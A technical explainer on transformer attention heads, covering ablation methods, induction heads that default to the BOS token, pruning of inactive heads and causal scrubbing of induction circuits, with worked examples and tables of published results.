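Weighting by value doesn't remove the current-token default. The current token's value vector is usually as long as any other, so the second head in the table looks the same after weighting. In Mistral-7B, half of the attention outside the sinks goes to the current token and tokens near it, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*. When a head attends heavily to the current token, subtracting that token's part, $\alpha_{ii} W_O v_i$, from the head's output shows what the head brings from other positions.

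### The length and direction of the whole output

Value-weighted attention treats each token separately, but the vectors that a head adds together can cancel. The length of the whole output is at most the sum of the separate lengths:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

For the first head in the table, the output has length 0.145 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0.055 if they point in opposite directions. The output norm (the left-hand side) captures this difference but no longer shows which token the output came from.

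A head's output vector can also be long but useless if it points in a direction that the rest of the model doesn't use. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) therefore scores heads by both the size of their contribution and its direction relative to the model's decision. In a binary classifier, removing the six heads with the highest combined scores for correct positive answers lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.014. Removing the six with the largest contributions lowered it by 0.007, and removing the six chosen by direction alone lowered it by 0.009. The differences are small, but they favor combining size and direction.

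Even the combined score only predicts what the model will do without the head. It can miss indirect effects, where the head's output changes what later layers compute.

### Five interventions

Ablation means replacing part of a model's computation to see what depends on it. There are at least five ways to ablate an attention head, and they test different things.

| Intervention | What the head writes at position *i* | What a change in the model's behavior shows |
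|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | Nothing | The model uses something in the output, perhaps only a constant |
| Averaging | The head's mean output over reference texts | The model uses the way the output varies around that mean |
| Forcing onto BOS | $W_O v_1$ | The model uses what the head writes when it leaves the BOS token |
| Forcing onto the current token | $W_O v_i$ | The model uses what the head brings from other positions |
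| Blocking the target | A mixture of the remaining tokens | The model uses the attention to that target |

Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its mean give different results when the head's idle output is constant but not zero. Suppose a head writes 2 units along some direction when it attends to the BOS token, and 5 units at the 10 percent of positions where it finds its trigger. Its mean output is then 2.3 units.

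| Intervention | Change at idle positions | Change at triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Averaging | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| Forcing onto BOS | 0 | −3.0 |

If later layers have learned to rely on the constant 2, zeroing the head damages predictions at every position, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the head performs its function everywhere. Averaging the head's output keeps most of the constant, and forcing the head onto the BOS token (BOS ablation) keeps all of it. If the idle output were zero, zeroing and BOS ablation would have the same effect.

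*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) warns that zeroing a head gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, and suggests replacing the head's output with its average as a more faithful test. But averaging can cause the same problem. In the example, the average is 2.3, which the head never writes. BOS ablation instead sets the output to 2, which the head already writes at nine positions out of ten.

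The average also depends on the reference texts. If the analyst averages only over triggers, the mean is 5, and replacing the head's output with that mean changes nothing at triggers, even if the model depends heavily on the head there.

For heads that attend to the current token by default, forcing all attention onto that token is the equivalent of BOS ablation. Each head then writes the output it would have written without a match, so the ablation removes only the information it brings from other tokens. BOS ablation would also remove these heads' default output, so a rise in loss could come from losing either one. If a head always attends to the current token, forcing it there changes nothing, and only zeroing its output or replacing it with its average can test whether the model needs the head.

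The most specific test is to block the attention that defines the supposed role. The analyst sets the target's score to minus infinity, and the softmax redistributes its weight among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. If an induction head puts 0.70 of its attention on the target, 0.15 on the BOS token, 0.10 on the current token and 0.05 elsewhere, blocking the target multiplies each remaining weight by about 3.3. The BOS token then gets 0.50 and the current token 0.33. The blocked head writes more of the current token's value than before, which can have effects of its own. In a head where the BOS token outscores everything except the target, nearly all the attention goes to the BOS token, and blocking is almost the same as BOS ablation.

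### Forcing induction heads onto the BOS token

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used BOS ablation to study how induction heads affect a model's confidence. They focused on entropy neurons, MLP neurons in the last layer that make predictions less certain. An entropy neuron writes a long vector in directions that have almost no direct effect on the predicted words. The model's final normalization then rescales the whole residual stream, shrinking everything else in it, so the predicted probabilities become more even.

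The inputs were 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens. In GPT-2 small, one entropy neuron, number 2378 in layer 11, became much more active in the second copy. When Stolfo and colleagues lowered its activation to its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron apparently helps keep the model from copying with too much confidence.

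To test whether induction heads cause this activity, the researchers forced the three heads with the highest induction scores (heads 1 and 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6) to attend to the BOS token. Forcing head 1 alone lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Forcing either of the others alone made little difference, but forcing all three brought the neuron close to its level in the first copy.

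For comparison, they randomly chose six heads from layers 5 and 6 that put more than 0.6 of their attention on the BOS token on average but had induction scores below 0.1. Like the induction heads, these heads attend to the BOS token by default, but they don't perform induction. Forcing their attention onto the BOS token had little effect on the neuron.

This shows that BOS ablation isn't disruptive in itself, but the baseline heads are a fairly weak control. If they also attend mostly to the BOS token on repeated text, forcing all their attention there changes less than half of it. The same intervention changes far more of the attention of an induction head that is attending to its target. The other two induction heads are a better control. Their induction scores are almost the same as that of head 1 of layer 5, so BOS ablation redirects about as much of their attention, but ablating either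 one alone hardly affects the neuron.

Stolfo and colleagues also replaced the output of head 1 of layer 5 with its average over the second copy. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. Most of the head's effect on the neuron is therefore the same at every repeated position, whichever token the head is copying. They interpret this constant part as a general signal that induction has occurred. An analyst who used only this average would have concluded that the head hardly matters to the neuron.

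Adding the same average output in the first copy did little to activate the neuron, so the signal isn't enough by itself. It also reaches the neuron indirectly. The largest direct contributions come from a head in layer 11 and MLP layers 8 to 10, while the induction heads' direct contributions are often negative. Measuring how well a head's output aligns with the neuron's input would have missed the effect or given it the wrong sign.

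In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) found a similar connection in models that answer questions using a supplied passage. They selected correct answers during which the induction heads were especially active, and replaced the outputs of the five heads with the highest induction scores with averages over a reference dataset. This raised loss and entropy more than replacing the outputs of five random heads did. It also made the entropy neurons less active in all three models tested, whereas the median change for random heads was near zero. Induction heads thus raise the model's confidence by supporting the right answer, but also lower it by activating entropy neurons. Averaging had a visible effect on the neurons here, perhaps because the reference texts included many positions where the heads were idle.

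### Blocking only the induction pattern

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) compared removing induction heads with blocking only the attention that makes them induction heads. They tested Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B on in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt.

In one task, the model labels strings of letters "Foo" if they repeat a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. In another, it labels pairs of words by their categories, such as a fruit and an animal, or a piece of furniture and a profession. The labels are arbitrary, so the model can learn them only from the examples.

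Crosbie and Shutova selected the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest induction scores on random tokens. They replaced these heads' outputs with averages over 500 long samples of ordinary English. Alternatively, they kept the heads but stopped each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category. In the letter tasks, they applied the block only to labels, colons and line breaks. As a control, they replaced the outputs of random heads in the same layers with their averages.

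The table shows accuracy in percent with interventions on 3 percent of heads, which is about 31 in Llama and 69 in InternLM2.

| Model and task | No intervention | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
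| Llama, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

In Llama, blocking the pattern causes more than 80 percent of the damage that removing the heads does in the letter task and the task with four labels, and 57 percent in the task with two labels. Removing only 1 percent of Llama's heads, about ten, lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 59.7 percent, and blocking the pattern in those heads lowered it to 65.3 percent. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 85.9 percent.

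In InternLM2, blocking the pattern consistently did more damage than removing the heads. This may be because a blocked head adds irrelevant content if much of its attention moves to ordinary tokens instead of a sink, while a head whose output is replaced with its mean adds only that mean.

The experiment is good evidence that these heads matter because of where they attend, but weaker evidence for the exact induction mechanism. In these prompts a label follows each colon, so the block prevents the last colon from attending to any earlier label. A head that attended to labels without matching the current token to an earlier one would lose the same attention. Crosbie and Shutova also compared the block with removing random heads, not with blocking other attention in the same heads.

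Khan and colleagues made that kind of comparison in their model in 2026. The model reads each answer option as a name followed by a description, and computes the option's score at a marker token placed in front. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of the model chose the option with the right name 66.9 percent of the time. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this to 16.2 percent, but lowered accuracy on the original questions only from 90.3 to 90.0 percent. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the text or the other options had no effect on how often the model followed the name.

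Removing heads one at a time would not have revealed this, because each head can look dispensable when many share a role. The largest effect of any one head was 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most important heads together accounted for only 29 percent of the summed effect.

A function can also have no visible effect because something else outweighs it. Khan and colleagues tested versions of the model that had learned to ignore misleading names, and these rarely followed the name. But when the researchers blocked attention to the descriptions, the models followed the name 56 to 58 percent of the time. The models were still processing the names, but the descriptions had been overriding them. The experiment used synthetic questions and only one type of model, which attends in both directions, but the same problem could arise in any model with competing sources of information.

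### Which heads a model can do without

If a head attends to a sink and writes almost nothing, zeroing it should be harmless, at least on that text. Guo and colleagues found that zeroing one such head in Llama 2 7B made predictions much worse on code from GitHub but barely changed them on Wikipedia articles.

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how best to find such heads. They used 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families and six measures of inactivity:

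- average attention to the first token
- the average entropy of the attention weights
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

They used each measure both as it stands and relative to the average for the head's layer, which gives 12 scores. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they computed every head's score, zeroed the heads that passed a cutoff and recorded the model's answer, so the zeroed heads could change from one question to the next.

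Choosing heads by first-token attention allowed an average of 4.6 percent of them to be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised this to 12.2 percent. On another test, of physical common sense, first-token attention allowed 10.0 percent and the best alternatives 21.4 percent. On a test of pronoun reference, the figures were 6.9 and 14.5 percent.

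These comparisons favor the alternatives, because the best of 11 scores was chosen for each model after the results were known. But a single score, the average output norm relative to the layer, also does well. In three models for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report it separately, they could zero 8.6 percent of heads on MMLU using this score, against 2.6 percent using first-token attention. In their overall ranking, it came first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. It made little difference whether they measured the output before or after the output matrix.

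As a measure, first-token attention did worst in the OLMo 2 models, partly because these models often have a second sink elsewhere in the text. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink. A head that attends mostly to that token puts little attention on the first, so it looks active by this measure even though its output may be tiny.

The cutoff for first-token attention also varies with the text. To select 15 percent of the heads in one OLMo 2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set it at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on the physical common sense test. At the lower cutoff, a head could be selected with only about 8 percent of its attention on the first token, which is too little to call its default. For the relative output norm, the cutoffs were 0.457 and 0.435, so a cutoff for that measure transfers more easily between kinds of text.

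In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about BOS attention. They permanently zeroed the heads with the highest BOS shares in all layers except the first and last, and compared this with two common pruning methods. Mag-SP chooses what to prune by the size of the weights, and Wanda-SP also takes activations into account. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests.

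| Model | Share pruned | Original | Highest BOS share | Wanda-SP | Mag-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5 percent | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.594 | 0.543 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 percent | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.618 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25 percent | 0.716 | 0.694 | 0.573 | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 percent | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.403 |

The two studies are compatible because Sok and colleagues did not test output norms, and BOS share can be better than these pruning methods but worse than the output norm. BOS share is also most reliable in deeper layers. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, removing a head with a high BOS share sometimes lowered accuracy.

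A model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy after losing heads that had a function. When Sok and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama's heads by BOS share, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6, compared with 10.8 under Wanda-SP. In Qwen3 4B, pruning an eighth of the heads by BOS share lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 86 to 32 percent, although the average over the eight tests barely changed. Sok and colleagues had chosen the heads by their attention on MMLU questions, and some of those heads evidently contribute when the model predicts other text or writes out a solution.

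## Induction heads that rest on the first token

On ordinary text, the induction heads of GPT-2 small almost always look idle. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, ran the model on 128-token excerpts and found that three induction heads (head 1 of layer 5, head 2 of layer 7 and head 1 of layer 8) put 79 to 97 percent of their attention on the BOS token. Li then ran the model on a BOS token followed by a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. Induction heads still attended to the BOS token during the first copy of the sequence, but put 84 to 93 percent of their attention on the induction target during the second.

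### A repeated name, row by row

In the example input "BOS Ada Finch waved and Ada Finch left", each word is one token. The previous-token head's output acts as a tag on each of the induction head's keys, such as "after Ada" at the first "Finch" and "after Finch" at "waved". The current token matches any tag that contains the same token. This table is computed from invented scores of 10 for a match, 6 for the BOS token and 0 for everything else.

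| Attending token | Matching position | Attention to BOS | Attention to the match | Word made more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, first | None | 1.00 | | None |
| Finch, first | None | 1.00 | | None |
| waved | None | 0.99 | | None |
| and | None | 0.99 | | None |
| Ada, second | Finch, first | 0.02 | 0.98 | Finch |
| Finch, second | waved | 0.02 | 0.98 | waved |
| left | None | 0.98 | | None |

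Nothing matches in the first four rows, so the head attends to the BOS token. The first "Finch" has the tag "after Ada", but the current token in that row is "Finch", and no visible position has the tag "after Finch" yet.

At the second "Ada", the head attends to the first "Finch", because its tag, "after Ada", matches. It doesn't attend to the first "Ada", whose tag is "after BOS". At the second "Finch", it attends to "waved" and makes that word more likely, although the text continues with "left". This is still induction, because a repeated token triggers it, whether or not the prediction is correct. The word "left" is new, so there the head attends to the BOS token again.

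The previous-token head has no such idle periods. It has to tag the first "Finch" when the model reads that word, whether or not "Ada" appears again, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing earlier positions. In Li's tests, previous-token heads behaved much the same on ordinary and repeated text, and on the repeated text they put 99 percent of their attention one position back. *What Survives the Reset*, which traces the circuit on "a b c a b", notes that this tagging requires an attention pattern that depends only on position.

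### How a match outscores the BOS token

If we ignore normalization and the other first-layer heads, the analysis by Elhage and colleagues makes the induction head's score the sum of two terms:

$$s_{ij} \propto x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^{\top}\big(W_Q^{\top} W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\big)\, x_{j-1}$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the token at position *i*, and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. The first term compares the current token with the token at position *j*, and the second compares it with the token before position *j*. For the second term to produce a match, the matrix in parentheses must give a high score when the two tokens are identical. Such a matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, this matrix had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the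 induction heads, as did the OV circuit that does the copying.

The BOS token has no token before it, so the previous-token head can only tag it with its own identity, which no later token matches. The BOS token's score only needs to be higher than a non-match's and lower than a match's, as 6 is between 0 and 10 in the example.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that induction heads without a match attend to the first token and "do nothing". That fairly describes the head's output, but attending to the first token is still useful because the attention would otherwise go to ordinary words. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that in Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head. The test covered heads of all kinds in two layers, but the reasoning applies to induction heads too.

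Olsson and colleagues report that they mistakenly left the BOS token out of their copying test. Some heads that matched earlier tokens on real text then got anomalously low scores.

### A rule in place of the attention pattern

The trace follows a simple rule: attend to the position after an earlier copy of the current token if there is one, and otherwise to the first token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described a test of this rule in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The Redwood team used two-layer models without MLP layers, which often had one previous-token head and one induction head. They replaced a head's attention scores with idealized ones and compared the resulting loss with the loss of the intact model and the loss after ablating the head:

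$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Exact attention to the preceding position recovered 99 percent of the loss difference for the previous-token head. Attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent for the induction head. The team then added longer matches of the form A B C … A B, where the head attends to C because two tokens in a row match. This recovered another 10 percent.

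The replacement doesn't recover about a quarter of the induction head's effect. It changed only the attention scores, so the missing part must come from where the head attends, not how it copies. The rule doesn't specify which earlier copy to prefer when a name has occurred five times, or how to divide attention between the first token and a doubtful match. The head may also match tokens that are similar but not identical, or perform a second function. A few positions with large losses could account for the whole missing quarter, so the rule doesn't necessarily fail at a quarter of positions. The team tested attention to the first token and to exact matches together, so the result doesn't show how much the default contributes.

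The Mistral-7B census provides evidence that longer matches increase attention. A one-token match raised attention at least threefold in 107 heads, and in 101 of them attention rose by a further factor of at least 1.5 as the match grew longer. But match length doesn't fully determine which earlier copy a head attends to. For 16 heads in the census that copy from earlier occurrences of the current word, a rule that always picked the occurrence with the longest match gave the same result as the head only about half the time.

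### Scrambling what an induction head reads

Redwood researchers also tested the standard explanation of where an induction head's queries, keys and values come from. They used the two-layer model whose first layer contains the "Democratic" head. Their method, causal scrubbing, replaces every activation that the explanation treats as irrelevant with the corresponding activation from another, randomly chosen text. If the explanation is complete, the loss should stay the same.

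They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than the current token alone. The intact model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the outputs of its two induction heads came from the other text. The explanation has to account for this difference of 0.053.

In the textbook account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token's original vector, its keys only on a previous-token head that always attends one position back, and its values only on the attended token's original vector. The researchers scrambled everything else, first for queries, keys and values separately and then for all three together. They then refined the account step by step. The table shows the percentage of the loss difference that each version recovered.

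| Version of the account | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adding average first-layer attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Adding the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Treating three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Adding exceptions for the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

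In every row, the product of the three separate results is close to the combined result. For the textbook account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36, and the measured value is 0.35. The errors in the three parts therefore seem to compound almost independently. The largest error is in the queries.

#### How the current token enters the query

The textbook account misses what the first-layer heads write when they attend to the current token. If each first-layer head *h* gives the current token a weight $\alpha^h_{ii}$, the part of the residual stream that comes from the current token is

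$$x_i + \sum_h \alpha^h_{ii}\, W^h_{OV}\, x_i = \Big(I + \sum_h \alpha^h_{ii}\, W^h_{OV}\Big)\, x_i$$

The induction head therefore reads a transformed version of "Ada", not just the original vector, and its query matrix was trained on that version. The textbook test keeps the original vector but takes the rest of the input from another text, so the query mixes "Ada" with an unrelated word. This probably disrupts the head more than leaving the rest out would, and part of the low figure of 51 percent may come from the wrong information the test adds.

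For queries and values, the second version of the account keeps what all the first-layer heads write from the current token, and for keys, what they write from the previous token. It still takes the heads' attention weights from the other text, so the weights are right only on average, but the induction heads recover 62 percent of the loss difference instead of 35 percent. The average amount of attention to the current token evidently matters a good deal, even when its variation from text to text is left out.

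The third version lets queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, which raises the figure to 76 percent. This fits Scherlis's result with longer matches. In "Then Ada Finch … Then Ada", two tokens in a row match, and an induction head that uses only the current token could not use the first match.

The fourth version corrects a problem with averaging. Three heads in the first layer, including the "Democratic" head, attend mostly to copies of the current token, and attention weights taken from another text don't line up with those copies. Since every copy supplies the same value in this layer, the researchers treated the three heads as if each position attended only to itself. The queries then recovered 97 percent, up from 87, and the whole account recovered 86 percent, up from 76. When the researchers gave these heads and the previous-token head their real attention patterns,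 the account recovered 91 percent, so the simplification loses little.

An analyst who dismissed attention to the current token as a no-op would therefore miss a large part of what the induction heads' queries contain. Transforming the current token seems to be the usual function of the heads that attend this way, rather than a default. The researchers did not find a main function that these heads perform elsewhere, although the "Democratic" head also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party".

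*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a similar division of labor in GPT-2 small. It measured how far each head's attention departs from the average pattern predicted by the token types. Three induction heads were among the twenty heads with the largest departures. The previous-token heads that supply them ranked near the bottom, as did duplicate-token heads in which each token in practice always attends to itself. An average pattern is therefore a good description of the heads that prepare the information, but not of the induction heads that use it.

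#### When the previous-token head attends to the current token

The last version in the table adds exceptions for the previous-token head. On "to" and on periods, this head often attends to the current token more than usual. After "a", it attends two positions back. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers sorted positions into typical and atypical, and took the head's attention from a position of the same kind in the other text. This raised the figure for the keys from 91 to 94 percent.

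In the trace, such an exception could mislead an analyst. Suppose the text began "Ada Finch to" and the previous-token head attended only to the current token at "to". It would tag that position "after to" instead of "after Finch". A later "Finch" would find no match, and the induction head would attend to the BOS token even though its trigger was present. A later "to" would match the earlier "to", and the induction head would copy the wrong word. Attention to the BOS token in one layer can therefore result from attention to the current token in an earlier layer.

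#### What the scrambling leaves in place

Causal scrubbing is a weak test of the BOS default. The BOS token's vector is the same in every text, so swapping the texts leaves it unchanged. If the induction heads write a constant when they attend to BOS, every test in the table leaves that constant in place. The choice of tokens also favors positions where induction is useful, although the researchers did not require the current token to have occurred before. When they measured all tokens, the accounts recovered less.

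### When training produces the default

When an induction head has no match, it could in principle attend to any token, as long as its output there does no harm. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, tested what happens when training does not penalize such harm.

They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 13 tokens. Each began with a BOS token and a run of random tokens. Then came a cue that stood for one of those tokens, followed by the token that had come after it in the run. The model can predict this last token by induction, but the best it can do for the random tokens is to give them all equal probability. With *k* random tokens, the training loss was

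$$L = L_{\text{induction}} + \frac{\lambda}{k}\, L_{\text{random}}$$

With λ = 0, only the predictable token counted. With λ = 0.2, the model also had to make good predictions at the random positions. Varre and colleagues called a second-layer head a sink head if it gave the first token more than 90 percent of its attention, on average, at the random positions. They kept only models with more than 95 percent accuracy on the induction task.

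Many softmax models developed sink heads with λ = 0.2, when the loss also penalized bad predictions at positions where there was nothing to copy. With λ = 0, almost none did, and most heads were copies of one another. Learning to copy was therefore not enough to produce the default. Ordinary language-model training resembles the λ = 0.2 setting because its loss covers every token. Sink heads were also more common when the cue was a repeat of the token, as in ordinary induction, than when it was a separate symbol.

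A head is classified as a sink head only by its behavior at the random positions. In a model with a single second-layer head, a sink head must also do the copying, since the model solves the task. With eight heads, some of the sink heads could be idle at the cue too, so the overall share of sink heads doesn't show how many of them are induction heads at rest.

Varre and colleagues also offer a reason why attention gathers on one token, when an even spread could often produce the same output. In a simplified model with one set of attention weights, a token with slightly more attention gets larger updates to its value, and a more useful value raises its score. They prove that, with a classification loss, attention eventually settles on a single token. This explains the concentration but not why it falls on the first token, since attention settles on whichever token starts with an advantage.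 That token's value vector also grows in this model, while the BOS token's value vector is usually short in trained language models, so the theory fits a sink that supplies a useful constant better than it fits a no-op.

#### Resting heads and retired heads

In large models, induction can appear well before most sinks do. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three language models at different stages of training. OLMo 1B had an induction circuit after 23 billion training tokens, but BOS heads did not make up half of all its heads until 264 billion. In the larger OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion. The first available version of OLMoE had already seen 20 billion tokens, so its induction circuit may have formed earlier.

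This makes it unlikely that induction heads need widespread sinks to form. But it doesn't show where the early induction heads attended when they had no match. Xu classified heads by their attention in sequences that end with a repeated token, where induction is possible. An induction head that attends to the BOS token only when nothing repeats would therefore count as an induction head in this test, not as a BOS head.

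Xu also found that induction heads can lose their role. Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. Some early induction heads became sinks, and the model no longer relied on them for copying. Others became duplicate-token heads, which no longer passed the test for induction but still contributed to copying.

A resting induction head and a head that no longer does induction can look the same on text without repetitions, because both attend mostly to the first token. When tokens repeat, only the resting head shifts its attention to the induction target. Li tried several families of summary statistics computed from attention patterns, and none reliably identified the induction heads.

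### The BOS token as a count

In the cases so far, attention to the BOS token meant that the head had found nothing to copy. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) shows that this attention can also help when the head does find matches, because it keeps the prediction from relying too heavily on a few examples.

They studied sequences in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last *k* tokens. These probabilities are new in each sequence, so the model has to estimate them from what it has seen so far. The obvious method is to find earlier occurrences of the current context and count what followed. But if the context has occurred only once, counting predicts the same continuation with certainty. Statisticians avoid this by adding a small number α, called a pseudo-count, to the count of every possible token:

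$$p(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha\,\lvert V\rvert}$$

*N* is the number of earlier occurrences of the context, *N*(*m*) is how many of them were followed by token *m*, and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that an induction head with a BOS token can compute this formula. Let the BOS token's value represent equal probability for all tokens. Let κ be its attention score, and let each matching token in the context add β to the score of a candidate position, so that a full match scores *k*β. When β is large, partial matches get almost no attention, and the softmax produces the formula with

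$$\alpha\,\lvert V\rvert = e^{\kappa - k\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of the BOS token's attention to that of a single full match. With five possible tokens and α = 1, the BOS token gets as much attention as five full matches, and its score is 1.6 higher than a full match's. The table shows what the head predicts after a context that B has sometimes followed.

| Earlier occurrences | Followed by B | Attention to BOS | Predicted probability of B | Probability from counting alone |
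|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

When the current token has not occurred earlier, the head attends only to the BOS token, as in the first rows of the trace. After one earlier occurrence, the head still gives the BOS token 83 percent of its attention, despite the exact match. As matches accumulate, attention moves to them and the prediction approaches the observed frequency.

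D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on such sequences, with five possible tokens and contexts of two tokens. When the probabilities after different contexts were unrelated, adding pseudo-counts was the best possible method. Trained models with a BOS token came close to it, and their induction heads attended to exact matches and the BOS token, as in the construction. Models without a BOS token smoothed their predictions by spreading attention over partial matches instead.

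In another task, contexts with the same last token had similar probabilities, so partial matches were informative. Here the models attended to partial matches even when they had a BOS token. The learned weights favored candidates that matched the most recent token over those that matched only the older one. Scherlis and the Redwood researchers found similar graded matching in models of ordinary text, where a match of two tokens also counts for more than a match of one.

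D'Angelo and colleagues trained their models only on the last token of each sequence, as Varre and colleagues did in their λ = 0 condition, yet D'Angelo and colleagues' models learned to attend to the BOS token. The difference probably comes from what the models had to predict. In Varre and colleagues' task, a match determines the last token, so attention to the BOS token at that position could only weaken a correct prediction. In D'Angelo and colleagues' task, even an exact match leaves the next token uncertain. In both experiments, attention to the BOS token formed where copying a token with full confidence would have raised the loss.

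#### Whether resting is part of the function

In D'Angelo and colleagues' task with unrelated contexts, attention to the BOS token is clearly part of the head's function. If an analyst deleted the BOS column and rescaled the rest, the prediction in the second row of the table would rise from 0.33 to 1, and the analyst would describe the head as a simple counter.

The case is weaker for language models. D'Angelo and colleagues set the BOS token's vector by hand to represent equal probabilities, whereas a language model learns a BOS value that is usually close to zero. Attending to such a token shortens the copied vector, which leaves more of the prediction to the rest of the model rather than pulling it toward equal probabilities. This could still act as a kind of smoothing, toward what the model would have predicted without the head.

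The pseudo-count in real induction heads also appears to be small. In Li's test with repeated random tokens, induction heads put 84 to 93 percent of their attention on a single match. Even if all the remaining attention went to the BOS token, that token would count for only about 0.08 to 0.19 of a match, compared with five matches in the example. A small pseudo-count may suit ordinary text, where one occurrence of "Ada Finch" is already good evidence for what follows the next "Ada".

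Softmax alone produces some smoothing of this kind. If a match and the BOS token have fixed scores, each additional match lowers the BOS token's share of attention, whether or not this improves the prediction. Resting would be part of an induction head's function in a stronger sense if training adjusted the BOS score to how reliable repetition is in the data. D'Angelo and colleagues' models come close to the best possible predictions, which suggests that training did this in their case. Researchers could look for the same adjustment in language models by training otherwise identical models on texts that differ in how likely a repeated name is to have the same continuation, and comparing how much attention a single match takes from the BOS token.

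## Naming heads with rare triggers or several functions

An induction head is easy to trigger, because any repeated token is enough. Other heads have triggers that a test text may not contain, and an analyst who sees such a head attend only to the BOS token may wrongly call it idle. Another mistake is to test a head on a single task and name it after that task when it also has other functions.

### Heads that look idle on the wrong text

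Barbero and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on rotary encoding, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. In their example, the tokens are BOS, "I", an apostrophe and "m". The head attends to the apostrophe at "m" and to BOS at every other token. An apostrophe further back does not trigger it, so the trigger depends on both the kind of token and its position. Barbero and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to position to the parts of the query and key that rotate fastest. They suggest that a slowly rotating part keeps the attention on BOS when there is no apostrophe, since slow rotation changes the score little with distance.

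In their 2025 paper on sinks, Barbero and colleagues measured the length of the head's value vectors. The BOS token's value was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest, so the head changes the residual stream very little by default and much more at its trigger. In the first layer, an apostrophe has the same value wherever it occurs, so the head in effect marks the current token as one that follows an apostrophe, rather than copying varied content as an induction head does. The mark might help later layers distinguish the "m" in "I'm" from other uses of the letter. Neither paper tested how the model uses the mark.

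On a text without apostrophes, this head would look permanently idle. If a trigger occurs independently at a fraction *p* of positions, the probability that *n* positions contain none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a trigger occurs once in 1,000 tokens, a 128-token excerpt has an 88 percent chance of not containing it. An analyst needs about 3,000 tokens to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

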